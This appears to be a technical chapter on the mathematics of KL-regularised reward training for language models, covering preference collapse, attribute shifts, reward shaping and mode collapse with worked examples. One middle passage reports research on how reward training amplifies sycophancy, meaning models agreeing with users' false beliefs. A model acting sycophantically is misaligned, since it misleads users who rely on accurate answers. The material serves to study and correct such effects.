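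When β is zero, the base model no longer determines how the policy divides probability among responses tied for the highest reward, so a policy that always gives the same one is also optimal. Some developers train this way. The RLHF Book shows a run with β = 0 that starts from the pretrained version of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward climbs over about a million sampled responses, while the KL divergence rises and then fluctuates.

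Training without a KL penalty may still keep the model near the base model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards the solutions closest in KL divergence to the starting model. For 0/1 rewards, Wu and colleagues prove that the always-correct policy closest to the base model is the base model restricted to its correct answers. Its KL divergence from the base model is −log c, where c is the base model's probability of answering correctly, or 2.3 nats if c is 10%. A run without any penalty could therefore end near the small-β limit, but the objective does not require it to.

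Responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other even if developers replace the base model during training. Suppose developers train to the optimum, adopt the result as the new base model and train again with the same rewards. Each round multiplies every response's probability by another exp(r/β), up to a constant. Song and Zhu show that m such rounds are equivalent to a single round with penalty weight β/m against the original base model. Additional rounds therefore increase the effect of differences in reward.

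### The cost of overturning a base preference

Suppose the base model favours response a over response b by k to 1. For the two to become equally likely after alignment, b's reward must exceed a's by β log k, which cancels the base model's preference. If the gap is smaller, a remains more likely, even if b always receives the higher reward.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a political prompt with two possible responses. The base model gives the left-leaning response 90% of the time and the neutral one 10%. The user prefers neutrality, so the rewards are 1 for the left-leaning response and 2 for the neutral one. With β = 1, the reward gap of 1 divides the base odds of 9 to 1 by e (about 2.7), leaving odds of about 3.3 to 1, so the trained policy still gives the left-leaning response 77% of the time. Making the responses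 equally likely would take a reward gap of log 9, about 2.2. Wang and colleagues propose exaggerating the rewards before training to make up the difference.

The figures are invented, but Wang and colleagues chose the example because a 2025 study by Westwood and colleagues found that people see most leading models as left-leaning. The result also depends on β, and at β = 0.1 the same rewards would cut the probability of the left-leaning response to 0.04%. Wang and colleagues use β = 1 because giving the reward much more weight tends to degrade the text.

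The required gap grows with the logarithm of the base odds, so even a strong base preference has a moderate price:

| Base preference for a over b | Reward gap for 50/50 | Reward gap for b to reach 90% | KL divergence at 50/50 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 2.2β | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 2.2β | 4.4β | 0.51 |
| 99% / 1% | 4.6β | 6.8β | 1.61 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 6.9β | 9.1β | 2.76 |

Each tenfold increase in the base odds adds 2.3β to the required gap. The last column gives the divergence budget needed for a reversal. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses these budgets to study companies that rely on commercial models for advice. The vendor's finished model takes the place of the base model, and the budget represents how far a customer's prompts can shift its recommendations. Park argues that a recommendation the model makes 99.9% of the time may be impossible for any customer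 to reverse, even one with good reasons to want the opposite.

The same reward can increase or reduce variety, depending on the base model's split. In the table, a reward gap of 2.2β makes a 90/10 split even but shifts an even split to 10/90.

### From single responses to attributes

A political slant or a dialect is a property of many responses, so its probability is a sum. Adding up the formula over all the responses that have an attribute g gives

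P*(g) = P₀(g) · E₀[exp(r/β) | g] / Z,

where P₀(g) is the attribute's probability under the base model and E₀[… | g] is the average over the base model's responses that have it. Call this average m₁, and let m₀ be the same average over the responses without the attribute. Dividing the two cases gives an odds form for attributes: the new odds of g are its base odds multiplied by m₁/m₀.

If the reward is independent of the attribute under the base model, m₁ equals m₀ and the attribute keeps its base probability at every β. Suppose the base model writes 20% of its answers to a question in a regional dialect, and the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. If answers in the dialect are correct as often as the others, the dialect's share stays at 20%.

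Independence can fail even when the reward does not depend on the attribute. Suppose the base model is correct 80% of the time in the standard language but only 60% in the dialect. At β = 0.2, the dialect's share falls to 16% because the checker rewards only correctness, which is less common in the dialect answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this analysis to explain why models often agree more with users' false beliefs after reward training. They prove that the change in an attribute's probability is its covariance with exp(r/β) under the base model, divided by Z. For an attribute that a response either has or lacks, this comes to

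P*(g) − P₀(g) = P₀(g) · [1 − P₀(g)] · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

When β is large, whether a group's share rises or falls depends on which group has the higher average reward, but a few exceptional responses can decide it when β is small. Suppose half of the base model's responses correct the user and always earn 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99% of these earn 0 while 1% earn 5. Agreement has a much lower average reward, 0.05, and at β = 2 its share falls from 50% to 40%. At β = 0.5 its share rises to 97%, because the rare reward of 5 dominates the average of exponentials. Average rewards are therefore not enough to predict the effect of strong optimisation.

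Shapira and colleagues also argue that the change is close to zero when the base model's probability P₀(g) is near 0 or 1, because the product P₀(g) · [1 − P₀(g)] is tiny. This argument holds only when m₁ and m₀ are of similar size. For example, an attribute with a base probability of 1% reaches 50% if m₁ is about 100 times m₀.

To see how often real rewards are higher for agreement, the team wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-N, which draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where its average reward was higher and less common on the others,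 as the theory predicts. Because the team had instructed the model to agree or to correct, the measured averages are not exactly those in the formula.

The odds form also implies that subtracting β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response with the attribute restores the attribute's base probability exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that, where training would otherwise increase agreement, this correction yields the policy closest to π* that avoids the increase. The correction requires a reliable way to detect the attribute, and they did not test it in training.

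Song and Zhu tested the formula for groups more directly. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to choose the next step in two small tasks, one with 8 safety tests to choose from and the other with 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. Each choice had a fixed reward, and they estimated the model's choice probabilities from 4,096 samples at each step. Over eight rounds of training, the changes the formula predicted from the initial probabilities correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics problem.

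To get these predictions, Song and Zhu had to fit an effective β for each task, and the fitted values were 3.0 and 3.5 times the nominal value. They attribute the difference to training that stopped short of the optimum. The experiment supports the formula's account of which choices gain and lose probability, but the policy moved only as far as one would expect with a penalty about three times as strong.

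### Why length matters

Because log-probabilities add up over the tokens of a response, a slight preference that recurs throughout a text becomes a very strong one. Suppose a developer wants plainer prose than the base model usually writes. At each token, the log-probability of the usual wording is 0.1 nats higher than that of the plain wording, a split of 52.5% to 47.5% if these are the only options. For two 200-token responses, one entirely in the usual style and one entirely in the plain style, the base log odds are 200 × 0.1 = 20 nats, or odds of 485 million to one in favour of the usual style. To make the two equally likely, the plain response's reward must be 20β higher.

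At β = 1, the plain response must have a reward 20 higher than the other response to offset its lower probability under the base model. A Bradley–Terry reward model would produce that gap only if raters chose the plain response 485 million times for every time they chose the other. At β = 0.1 the required gap is 2, which corresponds to 88% of raters choosing the plain response. A checker that awards at most 1 could offset the difference in probability only with β at 0.05 or below.

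Rewards usually don't grow with length to compensate, because the reward model scores only the finished response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a policy that reasons before answering departs systematically from the base model on a fixed share of its reasoning tokens, the penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

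The 20-nat figure compares two extremes, and most responses would mix the two styles. Raising the probability of the plain style from 47.5% to 50% at every token produces a total divergence of only 0.25 nats over 200 tokens, while writing plainly at every token produces 149 nats. Eliminating a habit therefore requires far more divergence from the base model than making it slightly less frequent.

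A base-model preference that affects only the start of an answer doesn't accumulate in this way. Suppose the base model begins an answer with "yes" 99% of the time and "no" 1% of the time, and would continue equally fluently from either. Reversing the answer then takes a reward gap of a little over 4.6β, whether the explanation that follows has 20 tokens or 2,000. At the same β, a reward can therefore be large enough to reverse the model's answer but far too small to change the style of its explanation.

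## When a biased base model distorts human preferences

Suppose a reward model matches human preferences perfectly, so that for every pair of responses its Bradley–Terry probability equals the share of people who prefer the first to the second. The optimal policy can still misrepresent those preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this to the KL penalty. Earlier work had mostly blamed the reward model, either because it was overfitted or because one score cannot describe people who disagree.

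### A 70/30 split of opinion

Take a question with two possible answers, and let 70% of people prefer answer a to answer b. The perfect reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The optimal policy multiplies the base odds of a by (7/3)^(1/β), which gives these shares for the majority answer:

| Base model's share for a | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
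| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99.998% |

With β = 1 and a base model that gives both answers equal probability, the trained policy matches the 70/30 split in human preferences. If the base model gives the majority answer only 10% of the time, training at β = 1 raises that to 21%, so the policy still favours the minority answer. With β = 0.1 and equal base probabilities, the odds in favour of the majority answer are about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the answer that three people in ten prefer.

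Developers cannot fix both problems by tuning β. If the base model gives the majority answer 10% of the time, β = 0.28 happens to reproduce a 70/30 split of opinion. But on another question where the base model also starts at 10% and opinion is split 80/20, the tuned model gives the majority answer 94% of the time at the same β.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where the policy virtually disregards minority preferences, preference collapse. In their main analysis, it happens because the base model almost always gives one of the two answers. They treat a small β as a separate source of bias. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for training with no KL penalty, where the policy puts all its probability on the majority answer even when preferences are split 51/49.

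In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. They calculate that at β = 0.1, an 80/20 preference leads the policy to give the majority's choice a probability of 99.9999%. They add that the optimal policy would also choose one of two near-synonyms nearly every time. This depends on β, since a 51/49 preference between two words becomes 98/2 at β = 0.01 but only 60/40 at β = 0.1.

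These figures depend on the reward being on the right scale. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that learned reward models are often badly scaled, and that dividing by β may bring the reward closer to the truth. If a reward model understated every difference in reward tenfold, setting β = 0.1 would exactly correct it.

To see how uneven real base models are, the team sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and computed the probability of one relative to the other. This relative probability was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's probabilities for the same pairs were spread much more widely. The team suspects that differences in response length are partly responsible.

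This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it seems, because a view's share is the total probability of all the texts that express it. A base model could be split evenly between two opinions even if, in almost every pair of individual texts, one is much more probable than the other.

Changing the type of penalty doesn't remove the bias. Xiao and colleagues consider the f-divergences, a family that includes KL. Each one averages a convex function f of the ratio π/π₀ over the base model's responses. With any of these penalties, the optimal policy still multiplies the base probability by a function of the reward. This function is exponential only for KL, so the other penalties generally don't reproduce the Bradley–Terry preference split, even when β = 1 and the base model gives both responses equal probability.

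The size of the error depends on the penalty. The reversed divergence, KL(π₀‖π), multiplies the base probability by β/(c − r), with c chosen so that the probabilities add to one. In the 70/30 example at β = 1, an even base model leads to a 68/32 split, and a base model that gives the majority answer 10% leads to 27% for that answer. At β = 0.1 with an even base model, the majority answer gets 94%. The minority answer keeps far more probability than under the usual penalty, but both distortions remain.

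### Is matching the split the right goal?

To motivate matching, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest are split among three other policies. A model that gives the majority answer 99% of the time could reinforce the dominant view among its many users.

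The survey example is the better argument. A manager who asks once gets one randomly drawn recommendation and doesn't learn the proportions. A response that reported the split would be more useful, and it could simply earn the highest reward. Matching the proportions matters more when a model answers the same question for millions of people, because its mix of answers can then affect the balance of public opinion.

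When one answer is correct, Christiano's objection to random policies fully applies, so Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts whose answers depend on opinion or taste. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. Amplifying the majority preference removes such error, as a majority vote would, but comparison data alone don't show which disagreements are errors.

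A different goal is to maximise users' average satisfaction. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer a, valuing it at 0.6 and b at 0.5, while the other 30% value a at 0 and b at 1. The average value of a is 0.42 and b's is 0.65, so the best policy is always to give b, the minority's choice. Giving a 70% of the time and b 30% of the time, to match the vote, achieves an average of only 0.49 because votes don't measure how strongly users prefer an answer.

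*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much this can lower the average value users get. In its model, each user values responses between 0 and 1 and picks the better of two with probability σ(s × gap), where σ is the logistic function, gap is the difference in value, and s sets how strongly the gap affects the choice. Votes are therefore more evenly split when preferences are weak, so they carry some information about preference strength. But the logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so strong preferences count for less than they should. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

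At s = 5, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average value. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. Instead of maximising a single reward, it looks for the policy that does best in head-to-head votes against any rival policy within the same KL budget. For RLHF with a KL budget, the worst-case distortion grows at least exponentially in s, and it has no upper limit if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. These worst-case results are little guide to typical losses, but they show that a majority-amplifying policy can't be defended simply as the one that pleases most people most.

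### Preference-matching regularisation

If matching is the goal, the penalty has to change. Xiao and colleagues replace it with an unknown function R of a response's probability and maximise the average of r(y) + R(π(y)). By the same calculus argument that gave the exponential formula, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be equal for all responses at the optimum. Matching requires π to be proportional to exp(r), so r must equal log π plus a constant. Substituting this for r leaves an equation for R alone, whose solution is

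R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants have no effect on the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and the last term adds C₂ times the number of responses. That leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy of the policy. The new objective is

E[r(x,y) − log π(y|x)],

which is the KL-regularised objective with β = 1 and a base model that treats all responses alike. The optimum is exp(r) divided by its sum over all responses, so the odds of a against b are exp(r(a) − r(b)), exactly the Bradley–Terry odds. In the example the output is 70/30 whatever the original base model preferred.

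This removes the base model's information about which strings are sensible text, along with its biases. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. Even if 10^30 of them were sensible, sensible text would need a reward about 147 higher than nonsense to appear half the time. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is per token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 7.2 compared with 5.5, but one of its answers degenerated into repetitions of the word "thank".

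A related difficulty is that the formula treats each wording as a separate response, even when two wordings express the same opinion. If answer b has two equally good wordings and a has only one, a's share falls from 70% to 54%.

The team brought the base model back as a filter to restore fluency. Responses whose base probability is above a cut-off get the new term, −log π, and the rest get the ordinary penalty with β = 1. Common responses then follow the Bradley–Terry split among themselves, and the base model continues to suppress rare ones. The experiments used cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Hardly any long response has a probability that high, so the cut-offs presumably apply to single tokens. If so, the proof for whole responses does not strictly cover the experiments.

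The team measured success by sampling two responses to a prompt and computing the KL divergence between how the trained model and the reward model split probability between them. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, a cut-off of 0.3 reduced this divergence by 29%, from 2.23 to 1.57. The best result for OPT-1.3B was a 41% reduction, from 1.16 to 0.68. A large mismatch remains, because a model that was certain of one response would score 1.57 if the reward model gave that response only a 21% chance.

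The improvement also had side effects. Llama's average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. With a cut-off of 0.1, perplexity reached 10.7. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the added term is supposed to raise it. The filter limits the benefit for minorities too, because opinions to which the base model assigns low probability stay below the cut-off and remain at a disadvantage.

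Slocum and colleagues offer a gentler version. They split the KL penalty into its two parts and give each a separate weight: α for the entropy of the policy and β for closeness to the base model. The optimum is proportional to

π₀(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x,y)/α).

Setting α = β gives the usual policy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward keeps its natural Bradley–Terry scale and the base model's log odds shrink to a tenth. In the earlier example, where the base model gives the majority answer a probability of 10%, the resulting policy gives it 65%, close to the target of 70%. However, the same scaling also weakens the base model's tendency to produce grammatical text.

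In experiments with 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1. Quality fell as α rose further, though the output never became mostly nonsense. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the model's probabilities less accurate estimates of how likely its answers were to be correct, and raising α made them more accurate than they had been before DPO. Ordinary DPO still worked best on easy and moderately hard mathematics problems, where concentrating on the most likely answer helps.

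### Reward shaping as a leader–follower game

Developers can instead keep the penalty and change the reward to compensate for it. In the political example by Wang and colleagues, with a 90/10 base model, rewards of 1 and 2 give the user's preferred neutral answer a probability of 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise that to 69% and increase the user's average satisfaction, measured by the original rewards, from 1.23 to 1.69.

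Wang and colleagues treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader chooses a reward between 0 and a cap B to maximise the user's true average utility, knowing that the follower will respond with the exponentiated-reward policy for that reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward gives B to every response with a utility above a threshold m and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy.

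Raising the reward of one response takes probability from all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. This increases average utility if the response has higher utility than the current average and reduces it otherwise. To maximise average utility, each reward should therefore be set to one end of its range.

The threshold is easy to compute from samples of the base model. Draw some responses, score them, and for a trial value of m compute the average of

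w · (u − m),

where u is a response's utility and w is exp(B/β) if u is at least m and 1 if it is not. This average falls steadily as m rises, so repeatedly halving the search interval finds the point where it is zero. That point is the threshold. Wang and colleagues used ten samples per prompt.

In the earlier three-response example, the base probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the utilities are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1 and a cap of 2, the threshold is 1.43, so C gets the full reward and A and B get nothing. The policy becomes 22% A, 13% B and 65% C, and average utility rises from 1.35 to 1.43.

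The gain comes with greater divergence from the base model, which rises from 0.32 to 0.47 nats. Lowering β to 0.88 with the original rewards gives the same utility at 0.41 nats, the smallest divergence possible for that average utility. With only two responses, shaping the rewards is equivalent to changing β. For example, rewards of 0 and 3 at β = 1 produce the same policy as rewards of 1 and 2 at β = 1/3. The threshold reward is optimal for a given cap, but not for a given divergence. Its practical advantages are that the threshold adapts to each prompt and the cap limits how far one overrated response can be amplified.

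Shaping removes the base model's preference for responses below the threshold, up to a factor of exp(B/β). It doesn't change the base model's preferences among responses above the threshold, because they all earn the same reward. It also doesn't aim to match a split of opinion, and the size of the majority doesn't affect the result. In the 70/30 example with the 10% base model and β = 1, a cap of 3 gives the majority answer a probability of 69%, and a cap of 5 gives it 94%.

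In their experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve and applied the rewards while the model generated text, without training it. On helpfulness prompts, one such method raised the average reward of Qwen3-8B from 2.76 to 3.23, and shaping raised it further to 3.33. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average rose from −0.24 to 1.87, and to 2.04 with shaping. GPT-4 judged the shaped responses at least as good as the unshaped ones in about 67% of comparisons on average. Because this figure includes ties, two equally good methods could score above 50%.

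Increasing the weight of a reward also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. When the team did this with an uncapped reward, the measured reward rose, but GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the responses at least as good as the base model's. Capping the reward at 2 for each token prevented this. The team also proves that the divergence from the base model is at most TB/β for a response of T tokens and a cap of B, but this bound is loose. With 128 tokens, a cap of 12 and β = 1, it allows a divergence of 1,536 nats.

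### Several base models at once

A developer who distrusts one base model can measure the penalty against several. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, solve this problem exactly. With base models π₁ to π_K and weights w₁ to w_K that add to one, the objective is

E[r(x,y)] − β · Σ wᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ),

and the optimal policy is proportional to

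π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · π_K(y|x)^w_K · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The weighted sum of log-probabilities in the penalty is the log of a weighted geometric mean. The problem therefore reduces to the standard one with a single base model, which is the normalised geometric mean.

For any two answers, the combined model's log odds are the weighted average of the base models' log odds. If one base model gives the majority answer 10% of the time and another gives it 90%, equal weights produce an even split, and β = 1 then yields the desired 70/30. If the second model instead gives it 50% of the time, the combined odds are 1 to 3 against the majority answer, and alignment with β = 1 raises its share to only 44%. If both give it 10% of the time, combining them changes nothing. The method removes only biases on which the base models differ, so a slant common to most leading models would survive. It also does not prevent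 the amplification that a small β causes.

With a geometric mean, a very low probability from any one model greatly reduces a response's combined probability. A response that one model gives half the time and the other gives once in a million has a combined probability of about 0.1%. If any model assigns a response zero probability, the trained policy can never give it. Adding base models can therefore suppress a minority view that only some of them express.

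Reversing each KL divergence replaces the geometric mean with the ordinary weighted average. The same answer would then start at 25%, and the policy could give any response that at least one base model can give. The reward would act through the factor β/(c − r) instead of an exponential.

Aminian and colleagues also prove that, with the usual penalty, the loss from learning the reward from n comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/n when measured by the regularised objective, and to 1/√n when measured by reward alone. Their analysis is purely theoretical and assumes bounded rewards. In practice, reducing bias with this method depends on finding base models whose biases differ enough, and each model must score every sampled response during training.

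## Why equally good answers do not become equally likely

Many prompts have several equally good answers. A graph may have six valid colourings, and a request for a short story has no single best response. After reward training, models often give one or two of the good answers almost every time, which researchers call mode collapse. They usually attribute it to too little exploration during training or poorly chosen settings. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether even a perfectly trained model would give varied answers. They count a policy as varied if every high-reward response has a high probability. The optimal policy π* often fails this test, and in those cases better optimisation would only bring the model closer to a policy that lacks variety.

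### Collapse in the target itself

The exponential is part of the problem because it turns small gaps in reward into large gaps in probability. If two responses have equal base probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward response becomes about 2.7 × 10^43 times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value.

Raising β reduces the gap in probability. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, a policy trained at low β collapsed onto the answer with the highest reward. At high β, the policy covered the good answers better but also gave more probability to the bad ones. Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus doesn't help, because the optimum is still exponential in the reward.

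If a checker gives every correct answer the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so the ratios between their probabilities match the base model's at every β. *SAGE* (2026) describes the KL penalty as concentrating probability more and more on the responses that the base model favoured. Among correct answers with equal rewards, the optimal policy does not increase that concentration, because their ratios stay fixed.

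When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In another simulation, one good answer had a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1, but the first was 6.7 times as likely under the base model. The two become equally likely only at β = 0.25 / log 6.7, or about 0.13. The trained policies did switch from the first answer to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With three or more good answers, there is generally no β that makes them all equally likely.

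### Positive probability can still be negligible

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability if the base model does, and concludes that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

The proof is correct, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1, the weaker response has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44. A program that drew a billion responses per second would need roughly 10^27 years to produce it once. Full support does guarantee that a suitable change in the rewards could make the response likely again.

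### Reversing the KL divergence

A popular proposal is to replace the usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π‖π₀), with forward KL, KL(π₀‖π). A common rule of thumb, which Lambert also gives, is that minimising forward KL makes a model cover all the peaks of a target distribution, while minimising reverse KL lets it settle on one.

GX-Chen and colleagues trace this rule to cases where the model is too simple to match the target. A single bell curve can't fit a target with two peaks, so the direction of the divergence determines whether the curve covers both peaks or only one. A language model can represent distributions with many peaks, and if it can match the target, both directions lead to the same result.

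The rule also concerns divergence from the target, whereas the penalty measures divergence from the base model. Under a forward-KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each base probability by the factor β/(c − r) from the previous section, where c is a constant. Two responses with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities is still the same as in the base model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the same policy is optimal under the usual penalty if the reward is replaced by −β log(c − r) plus a constant. Because the new reward depends only on the old one, responses with equal rewards before the change still have equal rewards after it.

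When rewards differ, forward KL favours the higher-reward response much less strongly than reverse KL does. With equal base probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the odds are about 200 to 1 under forward KL and 10^43 to 1 under reverse KL. Even at 200 to 1, the lower-reward response appears only 0.5% of the time. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, under common settings, both penalties tend to concentrate the target distribution on a single high-reward region.

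Some researchers think the direction of the KL divergence matters more than this. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) recommends other divergences as a remedy for lost diversity, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* blames reverse KL for reinforcing the first good response that training finds. However, the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a new target from each group of sampled responses and approximates forward KL towards that target. Because this changes the target as well as the divergence, the method's success would not show that a forward-KL penalty against the base model works.

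Forward KL may still slow the loss of variety during training, which an analysis of the optimum doesn't capture. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that reverse KL worked better. The paper suggests this is because forward KL kept the model's entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning.

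### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the optimum itself is varied. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adds a few steps to each batch of sampled responses:

1. Mark every response whose reward is at least a threshold τ as good.
2. Choose as the anchor z the good response with the highest base probability.
3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β log[π₀(z)/π₀(y)].
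4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

Dividing the new reward by β and exponentiating gives exp(r(z)/β) · π₀(z)/π₀(y). The formula for π* multiplies this by π₀(y), which cancels the denominator. Every good response therefore has the same weight, π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β), however rare it was under the base model.

The base model gives the two proofs from earlier probabilities of 30% and 0.3%. The checker gives both proofs a reward of 1 and failed attempts a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the bonus raises the rare proof's reward to 1 + 0.1 × log 100 = 1.46, and each proof ends up with a probability of almost exactly 50%. Ordinary training would leave them at about 99% and 1%. The bonus is proportional to β, so at β = 0.001 it would be less than 0.005.

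MARA bases the new reward on the anchor's reward instead of the response's own, so it ignores differences in quality above the threshold. In the three-response example, B and C have rewards of 1 and 2 and base probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If τ = 1 and β = 1, B becomes the anchor and C's reward drops from 2 to 1.41. B and C then each get 38%, and the average original reward falls from 1.35 to 1.15. Developers therefore need a threshold that only really good answers pass.

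Another problem arises if the checker reads only the final number. Pages of nonsense that end in the right number then also count as good, and there are far more such texts than clear derivations. The exact optimum would make each of these texts as likely as each clear derivation. In practice, MARA adjusts rewards only for responses the policy samples, so the problem may never arise in a short training run.

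To test MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on a prompt asking for a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs without MARA collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already gave more often. The formula predicts that the ratio between the two answers stays the same as in the base model, so it does not seem to fully explain the collapse, and the training process probably contributed. With MARA, many runs learned to give both answers about equally often.

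The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard algorithms that judge each response against others sampled for the same prompt. A different reward model scored the results on new prompts:

| Training | Reward on new prompts | Distinct answers out of 10 | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
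| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the gain with reverse KL could be noise. The forward-KL version did best, although the proof that MARA equalises good responses covers only reverse KL. Neither version improved semantic diversity, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

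In two drug-design tasks, MARA and the standard method each searched for high-scoring molecules using 10,000 evaluations. At the stricter quality threshold, MARA found 1,796 molecules to the standard method's 1,614 in the first task, and 1,235 to 1,098 in the second. Only the difference in the second task was statistically significant, and MARA's molecules did not fall into more structurally distinct groups than the standard method's.

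### Raters who prefer familiar text

The argument so far takes equal rewards for equal quality as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and judge easily read statements to be truer. They call this tendency typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

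r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π₀(y|x),

where r_true is the actual quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is. Inserting this reward into the formula for π* gives a policy proportional to

π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β).

The bias raises the base probabilities to a power above one. If α/β = 4, the exponent is 5, and two equally good answers that start at 60% and 40% end at about 88% and 12%.

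To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. The more typical response in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and they estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

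These estimates suggest that raters favour typical text, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Text to which a language model assigns high probability may also be clearer or better organised, which would give raters good reason to prefer it.

The estimates also can't go directly into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to a whole-response α of about 0.003. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.03 rather than 6.7. At β = 0.001, it would be about 3.9, so the bias could still matter when the penalty is very weak.

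MARA would cancel the bias among responses above its threshold, because it discards their individual rewards. It could not help an unusual response rated below the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training, called verbalised sampling. The user asks for several responses and their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. A collapsed model asked for one joke gives its most stereotyped one, but its most likely reply to the verbalised-sampling prompt is a varied list. The team argues that this list can approximate the range of jokes the model learned in pretraining.

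When asked to name a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. With verbalised sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities for the states that differed by only 0.12 nats from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a large collection of pretraining text.

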